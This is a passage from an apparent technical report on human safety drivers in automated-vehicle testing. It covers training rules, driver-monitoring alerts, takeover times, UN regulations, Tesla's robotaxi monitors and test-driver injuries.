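None of the American documents calls for evidence that a company's training reduces the number of failures its drivers miss. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a course outline, a description of the programme and certification that each driver has completed it. The department can use these to check what a company teaches, but not what drivers do months after the training.

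The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends reviewing the training programme at least once a year. The review should cover how trainees react to the course, what they learn, how they behave afterwards and what results follow, and it can draw on audits, trainees' opinions and performance reviews. A serious review of behaviour would include recordings from ordinary shifts, but a company could satisfy this recommendation with good exam results and favourable feedback alone. Trainees' opinions are weak evidence of learning, since Manser and colleagues found that people felt better informed after driving an automated car even though their knowledge had not improved.

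BSI comes closest to requiring proof of safety drivers' ability to intervene in a related specification on safety cases for trials, PAS 1881, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*. It says safety drivers must be able to intervene appropriately, including in emergencies, so that they can be "relied upon as a safety mitigation". A company that names its safety driver as a protection against collisions should therefore have evidence that the driver will intervene when needed, and a training certificate is only part of that evidence.

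### Whether nearly finished prototypes need less training

An early prototype may brake without reason, drift out of its lane or misread a junction several times a day, so its driver needs quick reactions and a good understanding of the software. A nearly finished vehicle behaves more like an ordinary car, but Favaro and colleagues oppose letting people with less specialised training supervise it. They expect better automation to make drivers more complacent, although they acknowledge in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that researchers have yet to measure the precise effect in driving.

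The consortium recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing but does not extend this recommendation to later stages. However, it warns that as failures become rarer, safety drivers must stay vigilant for longer, and monitoring them may become more important. Early crews have more to record and discuss, which justifies the second person. Later, that person would have less technical work but might be more useful for keeping the driver alert.

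California requires companies to match a driver's instruction and experience to the maturity of the automated system. A company could interpret this as a reason to assign its least experienced drivers to its most reliable vehicles. It could also interpret it as a reason to give drivers extra vigilance training when they move to a more reliable vehicle, because the less reliable one gave them little practice at staying alert while waiting to intervene.

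In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat the vehicle and its supervisor as a single system. To argue credibly that a road test is safe, a company has to show that the supervisor will be alert enough to respond to a failure in time and will handle it properly. It also has to show that the vehicle's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can realistically supervise.

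The risk depends partly on two quantities multiplied together:

unrescued failures per mile = failures needing rescue per mile × share of rescues missed

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real fleet.

| Vehicle and driver | Miles between failures needing rescue | Rescues missed | Miles between unrescued failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype, alert driver | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
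| Ten times better, less alert driver | 1,000 | 15% | About 6,700 |
| Ten times better, equally alert driver | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| A hundred times better, nobody watching | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the automation has improved tenfold, but the test is about 50 per cent more dangerous because the driver misses 15 times as large a share of the failures. The better vehicle makes the test safer only if the driver misses less than 10 per cent of them. The third row shows how much a company would gain by keeping its drivers as alert as they were at the start.

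Eventually the vehicle becomes so reliable that the driver matters much less. In the last row, nobody rescues the vehicle, yet unrescued failures are no more frequent than with the early prototype and its alert driver. The danger can therefore be greatest in the middle of development, when the vehicle still fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to hold the driver's attention. Koopman (2019) calls this stage the "valley of degraded supervision" and considers it a dangerous mistake to relax supervision as a prototype enters it. He argues that the need for stricter supervision diminishes only once the vehicle is nearly as safe by itself as one with a human driver.

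This supports Waymo's position for much of a test programme, but it does not show that supervision always gets worse fast enough to cancel out improvements in the vehicle. Koopman's graphs use hypothetical data. The experiments suggest that a 15 per cent miss rate is plausible, since Greenlee's participants missed about 12 per cent of hazards even when fresh, and the airline pilots missed 25 per cent of their announcements. But the tasks were different, and neither experiment followed the same monitors as an automated vehicle's failures became rarer.

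The calculation also counts all failures equally. If later failures are mostly harmless stops, the test could become safer even if drivers fail to correct more of them. If engineers have fixed the obvious faults and left mainly subtle ones that endanger pedestrians, the test could become more dangerous than the table suggests. The formula leaves out cases where a driver makes matters worse by intervening wrongly.

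A company might still want to reduce some training for late-stage drivers, such as detailed instruction on faults that engineers have already fixed. Cutting emergency practice would be harder to justify, because these drivers rarely use those skills at work. They also need more preparation for long, uneventful periods, and closer monitoring to check whether that preparation has worked.

It is hard to tell when a vehicle is reliable enough for lighter supervision, because a good safety record with a driver on board reflects both the vehicle's driving and the driver's interventions. To separate the two, a company has to work out what would have happened without each takeover. It must also look for failures that the driver missed but that happened to cause no harm.

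Even a complete count may be too small for a company to tell whether its miss rate is above or below the 10 per cent break-even point. For most vehicles, California requires at least 50,000 automated miles with a test driver before a company can apply to test without one. In the illustration's second row, the driver would need to rescue the vehicle about 50 times over that distance. If the driver missed seven of those rescues, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would put the true miss rate between about 6 and 27 per cent.

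Staging more failures would provide more data, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises companies never to stage them on public roads. On a closed course, drivers know a failure is likely, so they will probably miss fewer than on an ordinary shift.

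## Warnings that call the monitor back in time

Training, recordings and limits on hours all aim to keep a safety driver watching the road continuously, and warnings are for when the driver's attention lapses. To be useful, a warning must come early enough for the driver to look up, understand the problem and act. Its timing depends largely on what triggers it.

### Warnings about the person and warnings about the vehicle

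Some warnings come from a driver monitoring system, usually a camera aimed at the face, which sounds an alert when the driver has looked away for too long or seems drowsy. Because the system doesn't need information about the road, it still works when the automated driving system has misjudged the traffic, but it also sounds alerts on an empty road. It stays silent when a driver looks straight at an obstacle and waits for the car to deal with it, as some drivers did in the Volvo experiments.

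Other warnings respond to the vehicle or its surroundings. The software prompts the driver to take over when it detects that the car is nearing the end of the roads it can handle, a sensor has failed, something is blocking the lane, or it cannot classify an object with confidence. Unlike an alert about gaze, this prompt means the driver needs to act now, but it comes only if the software has detected the problem.

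### From a camera image to an alert

A typical monitoring camera uses infrared light, so it works in the dark and can often pick up the eyes behind sunglasses. Software finds the face in each image and marks a few fixed points on it, such as the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw. It uses these points to calculate which way the head is facing. Many systems also track the pupils, because people can look about 15 degrees to one side before they have to turn their heads.

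The software compares this direction with the areas the driver needs to watch at that moment, such as the road ahead or a mirror. A timer starts when the driver looks elsewhere, and a brief glance back at the road should not reset it. UN Regulation 171 sets technical requirements for Level 2 systems in production cars. Its original 2024 text, on EUR-Lex, counts drivers as looking at the road again only after they have looked back for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation demands it. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Manufacturers must also address repeated glances back and forth, for example by alerting the driver sooner.

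The same camera can measure how far the eyelids are open. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover more than 80 per cent of the pupil. Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues (2021) calculated it over a moving one-minute window in *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability*. A window that long smooths out ordinary blinks but makes the measure slow to respond. If a wide-awake driver's eyes close for six seconds, PERCLOS rises to only about 10 per cent, so a system also needs a separate limit for a single long closure.

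Once a driver exceeds a limit, the system sounds an alert and then escalates. For a driver who looks away and never looks back, Regulation 171 sets these latest times at speeds above 10 km/h:

| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance covered at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Shows a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration | 98 m | 181 m |
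| 8 s | Repeats the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | 157 m | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take control at once | 256 m | 469 m |
| 18 s | Starts its response to an unavailable driver, typically by slowing to a stop | 354 m | 650 m |

Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. If the car has to respond to an unavailable driver more than once, the driver cannot switch the system on again until they next start the car. A company that employs safety drivers can add a stage handled by people, such as Waymo's remote raters, to this sequence.

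### How accurate the detectors are

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built for safety drivers. It combines an infrared camera facing the driver with the cameras and laser scanner that the car uses to detect vehicles and pedestrians. For each object up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side, the software checks whether the driver's head turned towards it. Objects near the edge of the driver's view count half as much as those near the centre.

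Seven people acted as safety drivers on an urban route in Sydney, completing 25 laps in total. The researchers focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a street busy with vehicles and pedestrians. The software classified attention as regular on 15 laps and low on 10. On low-attention laps with few pedestrians, drivers turned towards no more than 20 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 30 to 60 per cent on regular laps.

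Gerling Konrad and colleagues report no accuracy figure. Their method, clustering, groups similar cases without labels that mark drivers as attentive or inattentive, and nobody established attentiveness independently. The classifier therefore separates drivers who turn their heads a lot from those who turn them less, but the researchers have not yet shown that the second group would miss more hazards. The classifier also doesn't account for drowsiness or eye movements.

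All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, but four had low attention on the second. The researchers see this as automation complacency. Familiarity could also explain it, since the software also counts parked cars, and a driver who saw them a few minutes ago has less reason to look again.

Matching a driver's gaze to objects around the car is promising. The car could warn the driver about a pedestrian only if the driver has not looked at them, which would avoid many pointless alerts. But the list of objects comes from the car's own sensors, so the check would not cover a pedestrian the sensors miss.

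Several studies have measured how accurately detectors identify drowsiness. *Driver Drowsiness Classification Based on Eye Blink and Head Movement Features* (2020) reports 84.2 per cent accuracy for a camera-based method that sorted drivers into two states, and 70.0 per cent when it had to distinguish more than two. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier eye-based detector that, in a test with just four participants, was right 97.8 per cent of the time, but only 84.8 per cent when people wore glasses.

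Sensors on the body have not clearly done better. *Awake at the Wheel* (2024) compared several methods on EEG recordings from 23 people. The least accurate was right 65.52 per cent of the time, and a neural network designed for such recordings 80.74 per cent. Zhou and colleagues predicted PERCLOS from heart rate, breathing, posture and steering data, and were off by less than two percentage points on average. Their data came from 20 people in one simulator, so the method still needs testing on new drivers in real cars.

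An accuracy of 84 per cent would produce mostly false alarms in a job where people are usually awake. Suppose a safety driver is drowsy for 12 minutes of a four-hour shift, and the system judges each minute separately, with the same accuracy for drowsy and alert minutes. It would correctly flag about 10 of the 12 drowsy minutes, but it would also flag about 36 of the 228 alert ones, or one every six or seven minutes. A company could require several flagged minutes in a row before sounding an alarm, but this would delay the warning to a driver who was really falling asleep.

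Signs of fatigue also vary with the task. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and six on a real track, before and after an hour of demanding memory exercises. The drivers felt sleepier afterwards, but their blinks lasted no longer, perhaps because they had to keep looking for targets beside the line. Heart rate variability and breathing changed in the expected direction. None of the differences was statistically significant, and blink data were available for only nine people in the simulator and three on the track. These results don't justify dismissing cameras, but they are a reason to test a detector in the job where it will be used.

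### How early a warning has to come

The shortest useful warning lead time follows from basic physics. Suppose that a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. The driver takes r seconds to respond to a warning, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car covers a distance of vr during the response and another v²/(2a) while braking to a stop. If the warning comes T seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at constant speed, the obstacle is vT away. The car stops in time only if

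vT ≥ vr + v²/(2a)

Dividing both sides by v gives

T ≥ r + v/(2a)

Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. At that speed, a monitor who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs a warning 2.5 + 19.7/(2 × 7), or about 3.9, seconds before impact to stop in time. The obstacle is then 77 metres away. The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an instant response to stop the car.

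Response time matters more than speed in this range. Driving at 65 mph instead of 44 adds only 0.7 seconds to the required lead time, while taking five seconds to respond instead of 2.5 adds 2.5 seconds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the required time at 44 mph rises to about five seconds. A driver who can steer around the obstacle may need less time, and a car that starts braking when it sounds the warning gives the driver more time.

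Alerts about gaze need a further term, because their timing has nothing to do with the hazard. In the worst case, the hazard appears just as the driver looks away, and the alert comes only when the permitted glance time, g, runs out. The hazard must then be visible for at least g + r + v/(2a) before impact. At 44 mph with the same response and braking, the choice of limit makes a large difference:

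| Alert after looking away for | Time needed from the hazard's appearance to impact | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.9 s | 116 m |
| 3.5 s | 7.4 s | 146 m |
| 5 s | 8.9 s | 175 m |

On a motorway with a clear view, drivers can often see an obstacle that far ahead. In a city, a pedestrian may step out from behind a van two seconds before impact, and an alert about the driver's gaze will help only if it has already brought the driver's eyes back to the road. Such alerts protect people mainly by shortening and discouraging glances away from the road, so fewer hazards appear while the driver isn't looking.

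### Measured takeover times

Engineering determines every term in the formula except r. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies to measure how long people take to respond to a request or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car.

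Several differences matter for safety drivers:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.
- Having the eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested this.
- People were a full second faster the second time they had to take over.
- Adding a sound or vibration to a purely visual request saved 1.41 seconds, again on the basis of few studies.
- People responded 1.35 seconds later when the request left them more time.

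Takeover time therefore depends on what people choose to do as well as on how quickly they can respond. Someone with a minute to spare may finish a sentence before taking over. The 19.79-second average came from a study with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that those drivers would need 20 seconds in an emergency.

Trained people in real vehicles may respond faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, discusses 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. These are probably the closest available figures to safety drivers' response times, but the companies supplied them, and they can't include cases where the driver never took over.

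The average takeover time is also the wrong figure to put into the formula, because many drivers respond more slowly and a lead time that suits the average driver would be too short for them. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, gives the time by which 90 per cent of drivers had responded. The 60 participants drove on a simulated motorway, and some read or played Tetris on a tablet while the automation was on. Of the most distracted drivers, 90 per cent had switched the automation off after seven to eight seconds.

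The required lead times at 7 m/s² braking show how much depends on the driver a company plans for:

| Response time | At 25 mph | At 44 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s, the mean in the manufacturers' reports | 1.9 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| 2.5 s, as in the example | 3.3 s | 3.9 s | 4.6 s |
| 7.5 s, enough for 90% of the most distracted drivers | 8.3 s | 8.9 s | 9.6 s |

### Why understanding takes longer than control

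Drivers can put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex, but they need several glances to know how to steer, and they must watch another car for a while to judge whether it is closing in. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, nine in ten of the most distracted drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds and had their hands and feet in position within six to seven. The same proportion took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer, so many of them were controlling the car for several seconds without knowing what was beside it.

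Lu (2019) had 34 people view traffic scenes for different lengths of time and found that their awareness of the surrounding cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds. This range is close to the mirror and speedometer times, although the methods had little in common.

The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) also found that drivers could take back control without fully understanding the situation around them. In two simulators, 97 people read, ate, did puzzles or used a phone until the car asked them to take over. They rarely checked their mirrors afterwards. Some phone users took over quickly but carried on with what they were doing, so they would have ranked among the best drivers on takeover time alone. Others took longer than ten seconds, but the situations were not emergencies and the researchers had told them to wait until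 they felt ready.

These findings help explain why researchers recommend more time than the formula requires. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in ten experiments with how long drivers took to respond. On average, drivers responded in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left them another six. Braking from 120 km/h accounts for about 2.4 of those six seconds. The rest gives drivers time to take in the traffic and choose between braking and steering.

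A safety driver who has been watching the road already has most of this understanding and may need only the shorter times. But the alerts are mainly for a driver who has been looking at a phone, and who is in the same position as the Tetris players. A company that bases its lead times on the reactions of attentive staff will therefore set them too short.

### Failures the system has not noticed

An automated driving system can't warn anyone about a failure it has not detected. Regulation 171 reflects this limit by requiring the car to tell the driver about system limits and faults that it has "detected". Most research on takeover times does not address this problem. Kuehn and colleagues simulated perfect automation that recognised every limit, and told participants so. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request.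 Those conditions are the relevant ones for a safety driver, whose main purpose is to catch what the software misses.

One way to catch hazards that the driving software misses is to add a second, independent detector. Suppose the driving software misses one hazard in 1,000 and a separate collision warning misses one in 20. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in 20,000. But the second detector adds little if the same fog or oddly shaped trailer makes both fail. Using different sensors and software makes shared failures less likely, but a company still has to test for them rather than simply multiply the two rates.

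Another approach is to warn the driver when the software is uncertain, without waiting for it to predict a collision. Classification software can attach a probability to each object, and an object whose label keeps changing is a good reason to alert the driver. The warning could come several seconds earlier this way. But software that has learned from examples can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when it meets something unfamiliar, and an object that the sensors never pick up gets no probability. City streets are also full of ambiguous but harmless objects, so a cautious threshold would produce constant alerts.

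Automatic emergency braking does not have to wait for the driver to respond. At 44 mph, it can start as late as about 1.4 seconds before impact, whereas a warning has to come 3.9 seconds before. The extra 2.5 seconds give the system better evidence, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road. Automatic braking is the strongest of the three replies for obstacles straight ahead, and Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash support it. However, it does not correct a car that runs a red light or turns into the wrong lane, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. It also works only if the system has detected the obstacle.

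Alerts about the driver's gaze do not depend on the car detecting a problem. They bring the driver's attention back to the road, and the driver may then spot a failure the car has missed. A test vehicle needs both these alerts and warnings about problems the car has detected, because they cover different gaps.

### False alarms and automatic answers

Warning earlier gives drivers more time but produces more false alarms, because a prediction about the next ten seconds is less certain than one about the next two. Even a correct warning can seem false if nothing is visible yet. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. They conclude that giving drivers some time beyond what they need improves results, but giving them too much worsens results.

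*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes adjusting how early the car asks the driver to take over, based on the driver and the situation. The car predicts how long the driver will need and adds a buffer, so someone holding a phone would get an earlier request than someone watching the road. However, the prediction has to be right before the request goes out, and the scheme only works for problems the car can detect well in advance.

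Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to real ones. A driver who has dismissed 30 drowsiness alerts while wide awake has learned to ignore them, and may dismiss the next one just as quickly even if it is correct. In signal detection terms, the driver has adopted a stricter criterion for taking the alert seriously.

Railways have long dealt with a related problem. Many trains have a dead man's pedal or handle that the driver must keep operating, or a device that regularly prompts the driver to confirm that they are awake. The train typically brakes if the driver fails to respond. Bosch and colleagues cite early experiments and operational studies in which drivers learned to answer these devices automatically, and kept responding correctly even as their vigilance and awareness of the line declined. In their own simulator, drivers missed slightly fewer reminders on the second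 drive than on the first, although they felt much sleepier. The difference was small, but there was no sign that the device had detected their fatigue.

These devices are useful for detecting a driver who has collapsed or fallen fast asleep, but they are poor at detecting one who is awake and no longer paying attention to the track. A hands-on-wheel alert in a car has the same weakness, because the driver can satisfy it by tugging the wheel slightly while reading a message. Waymo's questions about current driving conditions are harder to answer by habit because the right answer depends on what is outside, though a driver could still learn the answer if conditions rarely change.

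### Current rules and ratings

UN rules treat supervised and unsupervised automation separately. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves and let the driver do other things. According to the text at MarkLines, when the system asks the driver to take over, it must switch off any built-in screen the driver has been using for something else, and the car must be able to stop if the driver does not respond. The Department for Transport says the driver has ten seconds to take over. An amendment that came into force in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

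Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, whose drivers have a task more like a safety driver's. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, reviewed the draft for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. He welcomed the requirement to monitor the eyes. Under the older rules, a car only had to check for hands on the wheel, and a driver could let go for a minute before the system switched off. But he considered the draft's five seconds far too long to wait before alerting a driver who has looked away. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings sets the limit at 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h. He also cited a study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

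Mütze's argument is stronger for safety drivers than for private ones, because safety drivers supervise unfinished software, often in cities. In the Tempe crash, the driver's last look down lasted about five seconds. A 3.5-second limit would have produced an alert roughly 2.5 seconds before impact, and a five-second limit only one second before. A shorter limit also produces more alerts, including some for drivers checking a side street, so it works best with a system that can identify which areas matter at a junction.

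In June 2026, UN delegates adopted a new version of Regulation 171 and a new regulation for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation on automated driving as the first global rules for such systems. The new version of Regulation 171 strengthens driver monitoring but also allows cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver. On motorways, they may do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), which is critical of the change. Drivers will have less to do and more to check, the combination Bainbridge warned about.

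These regulations apply to cars on sale in the countries that have adopted them, which do not include the United States. They set no standard for alerts in an American test fleet.

Consumer ratings have no legal force, but they put pressure on manufacturers. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, began grading assisted driving in 2020, assessing both how well a system drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged. That year, the Tesla Model 3 performed very well technically but was graded only "moderate" because it did too little to keep drivers involved. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published its first ratings of safeguards for keeping drivers engaged in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's eyes and hands and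 escalate its alerts quickly.

### Whether alerts change behaviour

Regulators have tightened the rules without much evidence from everyday driving. When a UN working group discussed the new version of Regulation 171 in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The working group's chair said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

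In a study the IIHS released in September 2024, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot used it for a month. They soon learned to answer the first reminder within seconds, and the stronger warnings that followed an unanswered reminder became much rarer. Over the same month, they spent more of their time looking away or doing other things. The alerts had clearly changed their behaviour, but the drivers had learned how to satisfy the alerts rather than how to stay attentive. That version of Autopilot checked mainly for movement of the steering wheel, so a camera that tracks the eyes might have done better. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and its drivers might have been even less attentive without them.

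An employer can follow up on alerts in ways that a car manufacturer cannot. It can count each safety driver's alerts, review the video of each one and talk to any driver whose count is rising. A falling count is harder to interpret because the driver may be watching the road more or may have learned to look up just in time to avoid an alert. To tell which, a supervisor needs the total time the driver spent looking away, including glances too short to trigger an alert.

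## Safety monitors in current robotaxi fleets

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. By August 2026, the Austin cars seemed to be running without monitors. Elsewhere, Tesla's monitors have sat in the driver's seat. A monitor's job depends on which seat they occupy and which controls they have, but Tesla has disclosed little about how it prepares people for it.

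### Where Tesla's monitors sat

Monitors in the passenger seat could stop the car or make it pull over, as Electrek reported at the launch, but they could not steer. Stopping was enough in some early incidents. Futurism describes a video in which a robotaxi turned towards a space that a UPS truck was backing into, and the monitor prevented a collision by touching "Stop in Lane" on the screen. Fortune (2025) quotes a passenger whose monitor had to stop the car because it had not detected a train.

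A stop button is less useful at higher speeds when an obstacle appears suddenly. The Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle all steered around it. It came back into view when their car was about 60 metres away, travelling at up to 70 km/h. Even if a stop button triggered emergency braking at 7 m/s², a car at 70 km/h would need 27 metres to stop. That would leave 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, for a monitor to recognise the danger and press the button. Tesla's first trips were on slower streets, where a car can stop in a shorter distance.

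Sitting in the passenger seat also made it harder for a monitor to take the wheel when a car got stuck. Electrek (2025) reports that during a ride by the investment firm Ark Invest, a robotaxi could not complete a left turn, and the monitor had to get out in traffic to reach the driver's seat.

Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat when the service expanded to highways on 1 September 2025, according to Electrek. In November, Electrek (2025) still placed the Austin monitors on the passenger side, so the seat may have depended on the trip. In the San Francisco Bay Area, employees sat behind the wheel and were responsible for the car at all times, as with any Level 2 system. Tesla had not applied for the permit it needed to run a Level 4 service there. SAE's guidance for test drivers does not cover these employees because it excludes Level 2, although their task is much the same as that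 of the drivers it covers.

The same article reports a video of a Bay Area safety driver asleep in the car. One video cannot show how common this is, but Tesla had good reason to expect it, because some of Google's commuters had fallen asleep in 2013 or earlier and a Waymo safety driver fell asleep in 2018.

### What Tesla has disclosed about training and supervision

Tesla does not appear to have published how it trains its in-car monitors, how long they work at a stretch or how it checks their attention. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), Tesla and five other companies answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator, but the questions concerned remote staff. Tesla said in its letter that it reminds its ride-service staff every week to rest well and arrive fit for duty. These reminders may help staff plan their sleep, but a supervisor cannot use them to check whether anyone is watching the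 road during a shift.

Javier Medrano, who managed the safety operators testing Full Self-Driving in Houston before Tesla launched its robotaxi service there, is suing the company for wrongful dismissal. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* summarises his claims, which he has not yet proved. Tesla did not comment on them.

Medrano says that Tesla increased the number of vehicles and operators he managed from 15 to 38, across three shifts, although its own safety baseline was 15 operators per manager. He had to review camera footage, ride along every week and investigate incidents. He says the operators worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week. He also says that after a test vehicle hit someone at 2:05 one morning in March 2025, he handled the emergency call while asleep, gave unsafe guidance and later could not remember it.

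If this account is accurate, Tesla adopted two sensible checks, footage reviews and ride-alongs, but did not provide enough people to carry them out. Working 60 hours a week each, 38 operators produce 2,280 hours of footage a week, and a manager would need about 23 hours to watch 1 per cent of it. Even the baseline of 15 operators per manager is close to the ratio at Uber's Tempe site, where supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

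### What crash reports can reveal about interventions

Tesla has not made clear how often its monitors intervened, or how often they failed to intervene when they should have. Riders' videos mainly capture dramatic cases. Federal crash reports don't cover successful interventions, because no crash occurs. When there is a crash, the report's written narrative may show whether the monitor acted. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they let NHTSA publish these narratives, and Waymo added in its letter that some other companies do not.

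Crash statistics also depend on how soon after a takeover a crash must happen to be counted. In a letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned Tesla's use of a five-second window in its safety figures for Full Self-Driving, when the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from the software and crashed ten seconds later, the crash would count under the federal rule but not in Tesla's figures. A short window can therefore leave out crashes in which the automation created a problem and the driver took over too late to fix it.

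### Austin without monitors

Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the monitors from its Austin cars, but the change took months. In August, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported signs that the whole Austin service had become driverless, citing the founder of a website that tracks the fleet. Bonk (2026) also presented this as a possibility in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). It is less clear whether every car in Tesla's other cities also runs without a monitor.

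Tesla also introduced its Cybercab in Austin that month. The car has no steering wheel or brake pedal (Arab News, 2026), so an employee on board could not drive it in the usual way. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* lists "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons for riders. Passengers can do part of what the first monitors did, but they have no training and no duty to watch the road.

### Injuries from sudden braking

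Waymo and Zoox still employ test drivers, some of whom have been injured when the vehicles braked or swerved suddenly. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises TechCrunch's 27 August 2026 report on injury records it obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The records list at least 24 such injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs testers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

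One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Another had a hand on or near the steering wheel when the car unexpectedly reversed. The wheel spun, caught the hand and bent it until the driver heard a crack. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had detected something that was not there. The risk of the job cannot be compared with that of other driving work without the number of hours driven.

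Uber had added its one-second braking pause to avoid such jolts, which left Herzberg with less protection. Hard braking protects people outside the car, but it can needlessly injure the person in the driving seat when the software is wrong. The usual posture, with hands close to the wheel, also risks injury if the wheel can move violently. Drivers who have been hurt may start taking over earlier, at weaker signs of trouble, to avoid another jolt. A company that counted only takeovers could mistake the increase for better detection of problems.

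### What Chinese safety drivers said about the work

The interviews by Chu and colleagues give the fullest picture of the job from the drivers' perspective. They recruited 26 participants through professional groups, social platforms and personal contacts, and interviewed each for about an hour between March and July 2022. Twenty-four were men, most were under 40, and nine had already left the job. This sample cannot show how common an experience is among safety drivers in China, let alone elsewhere.

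Training lasted from a few weeks to several months and moved from simple closed courses to busy city streets, supervised by a coach or senior driver. One driver had to pass three exams and said that about half his group failed. Even so, many drivers thought the theory lessons did little to help them predict what the car would do. One had learned in training that the radar often missed low objects, but struggled to apply this when one suddenly appeared. After that first surprise, he remembered the lesson and could handle such objects better. Experiencing a failure also changed people's behaviour more than a warning did in the Berlin experiments, but on a public road that experience could be a crash.

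Companies usually paid less attention to how well drivers understood the car after their novice period. Each software update could make that understanding out of date, and drivers, who had no official way to check it, worked out the new version's limits in traffic.

Few drivers reported losing concentration, but some found the work tiring or boring. One called it "very brain-intensive" and felt exhausted by the end of the day. Another complained, "You can't learn anything just by staring at this car every day." Much of the boredom they described was about having no future in the job. Drivers expected better automation to make them redundant, and one hoped the technology would improve enough to make his work easier but not enough to replace him.

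Fear of blame also put pressure on the drivers. Accident rates counted heavily in their performance reviews, and eight drivers said an accident could bring punishment or dismissal. Chinese traffic law held drivers responsible for violations even when the automation had caused them. Companies paid some drivers compensation but could not restore the points on their licences. Two-thirds of the drivers considered their company's system for assigning responsibility unfair. One explained that a driver who took over just before a crash might be blamed for causing it, but that doing nothing meant failing to do the job.

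This pressure gives drivers a strong reason to watch the road, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software might handle it correctly. But it also gives them a reason to hide lapses, so their reassuring reports about their attention are harder to trust. A company that punishes every accident may also learn less about near misses, because it relies on drivers to describe them.

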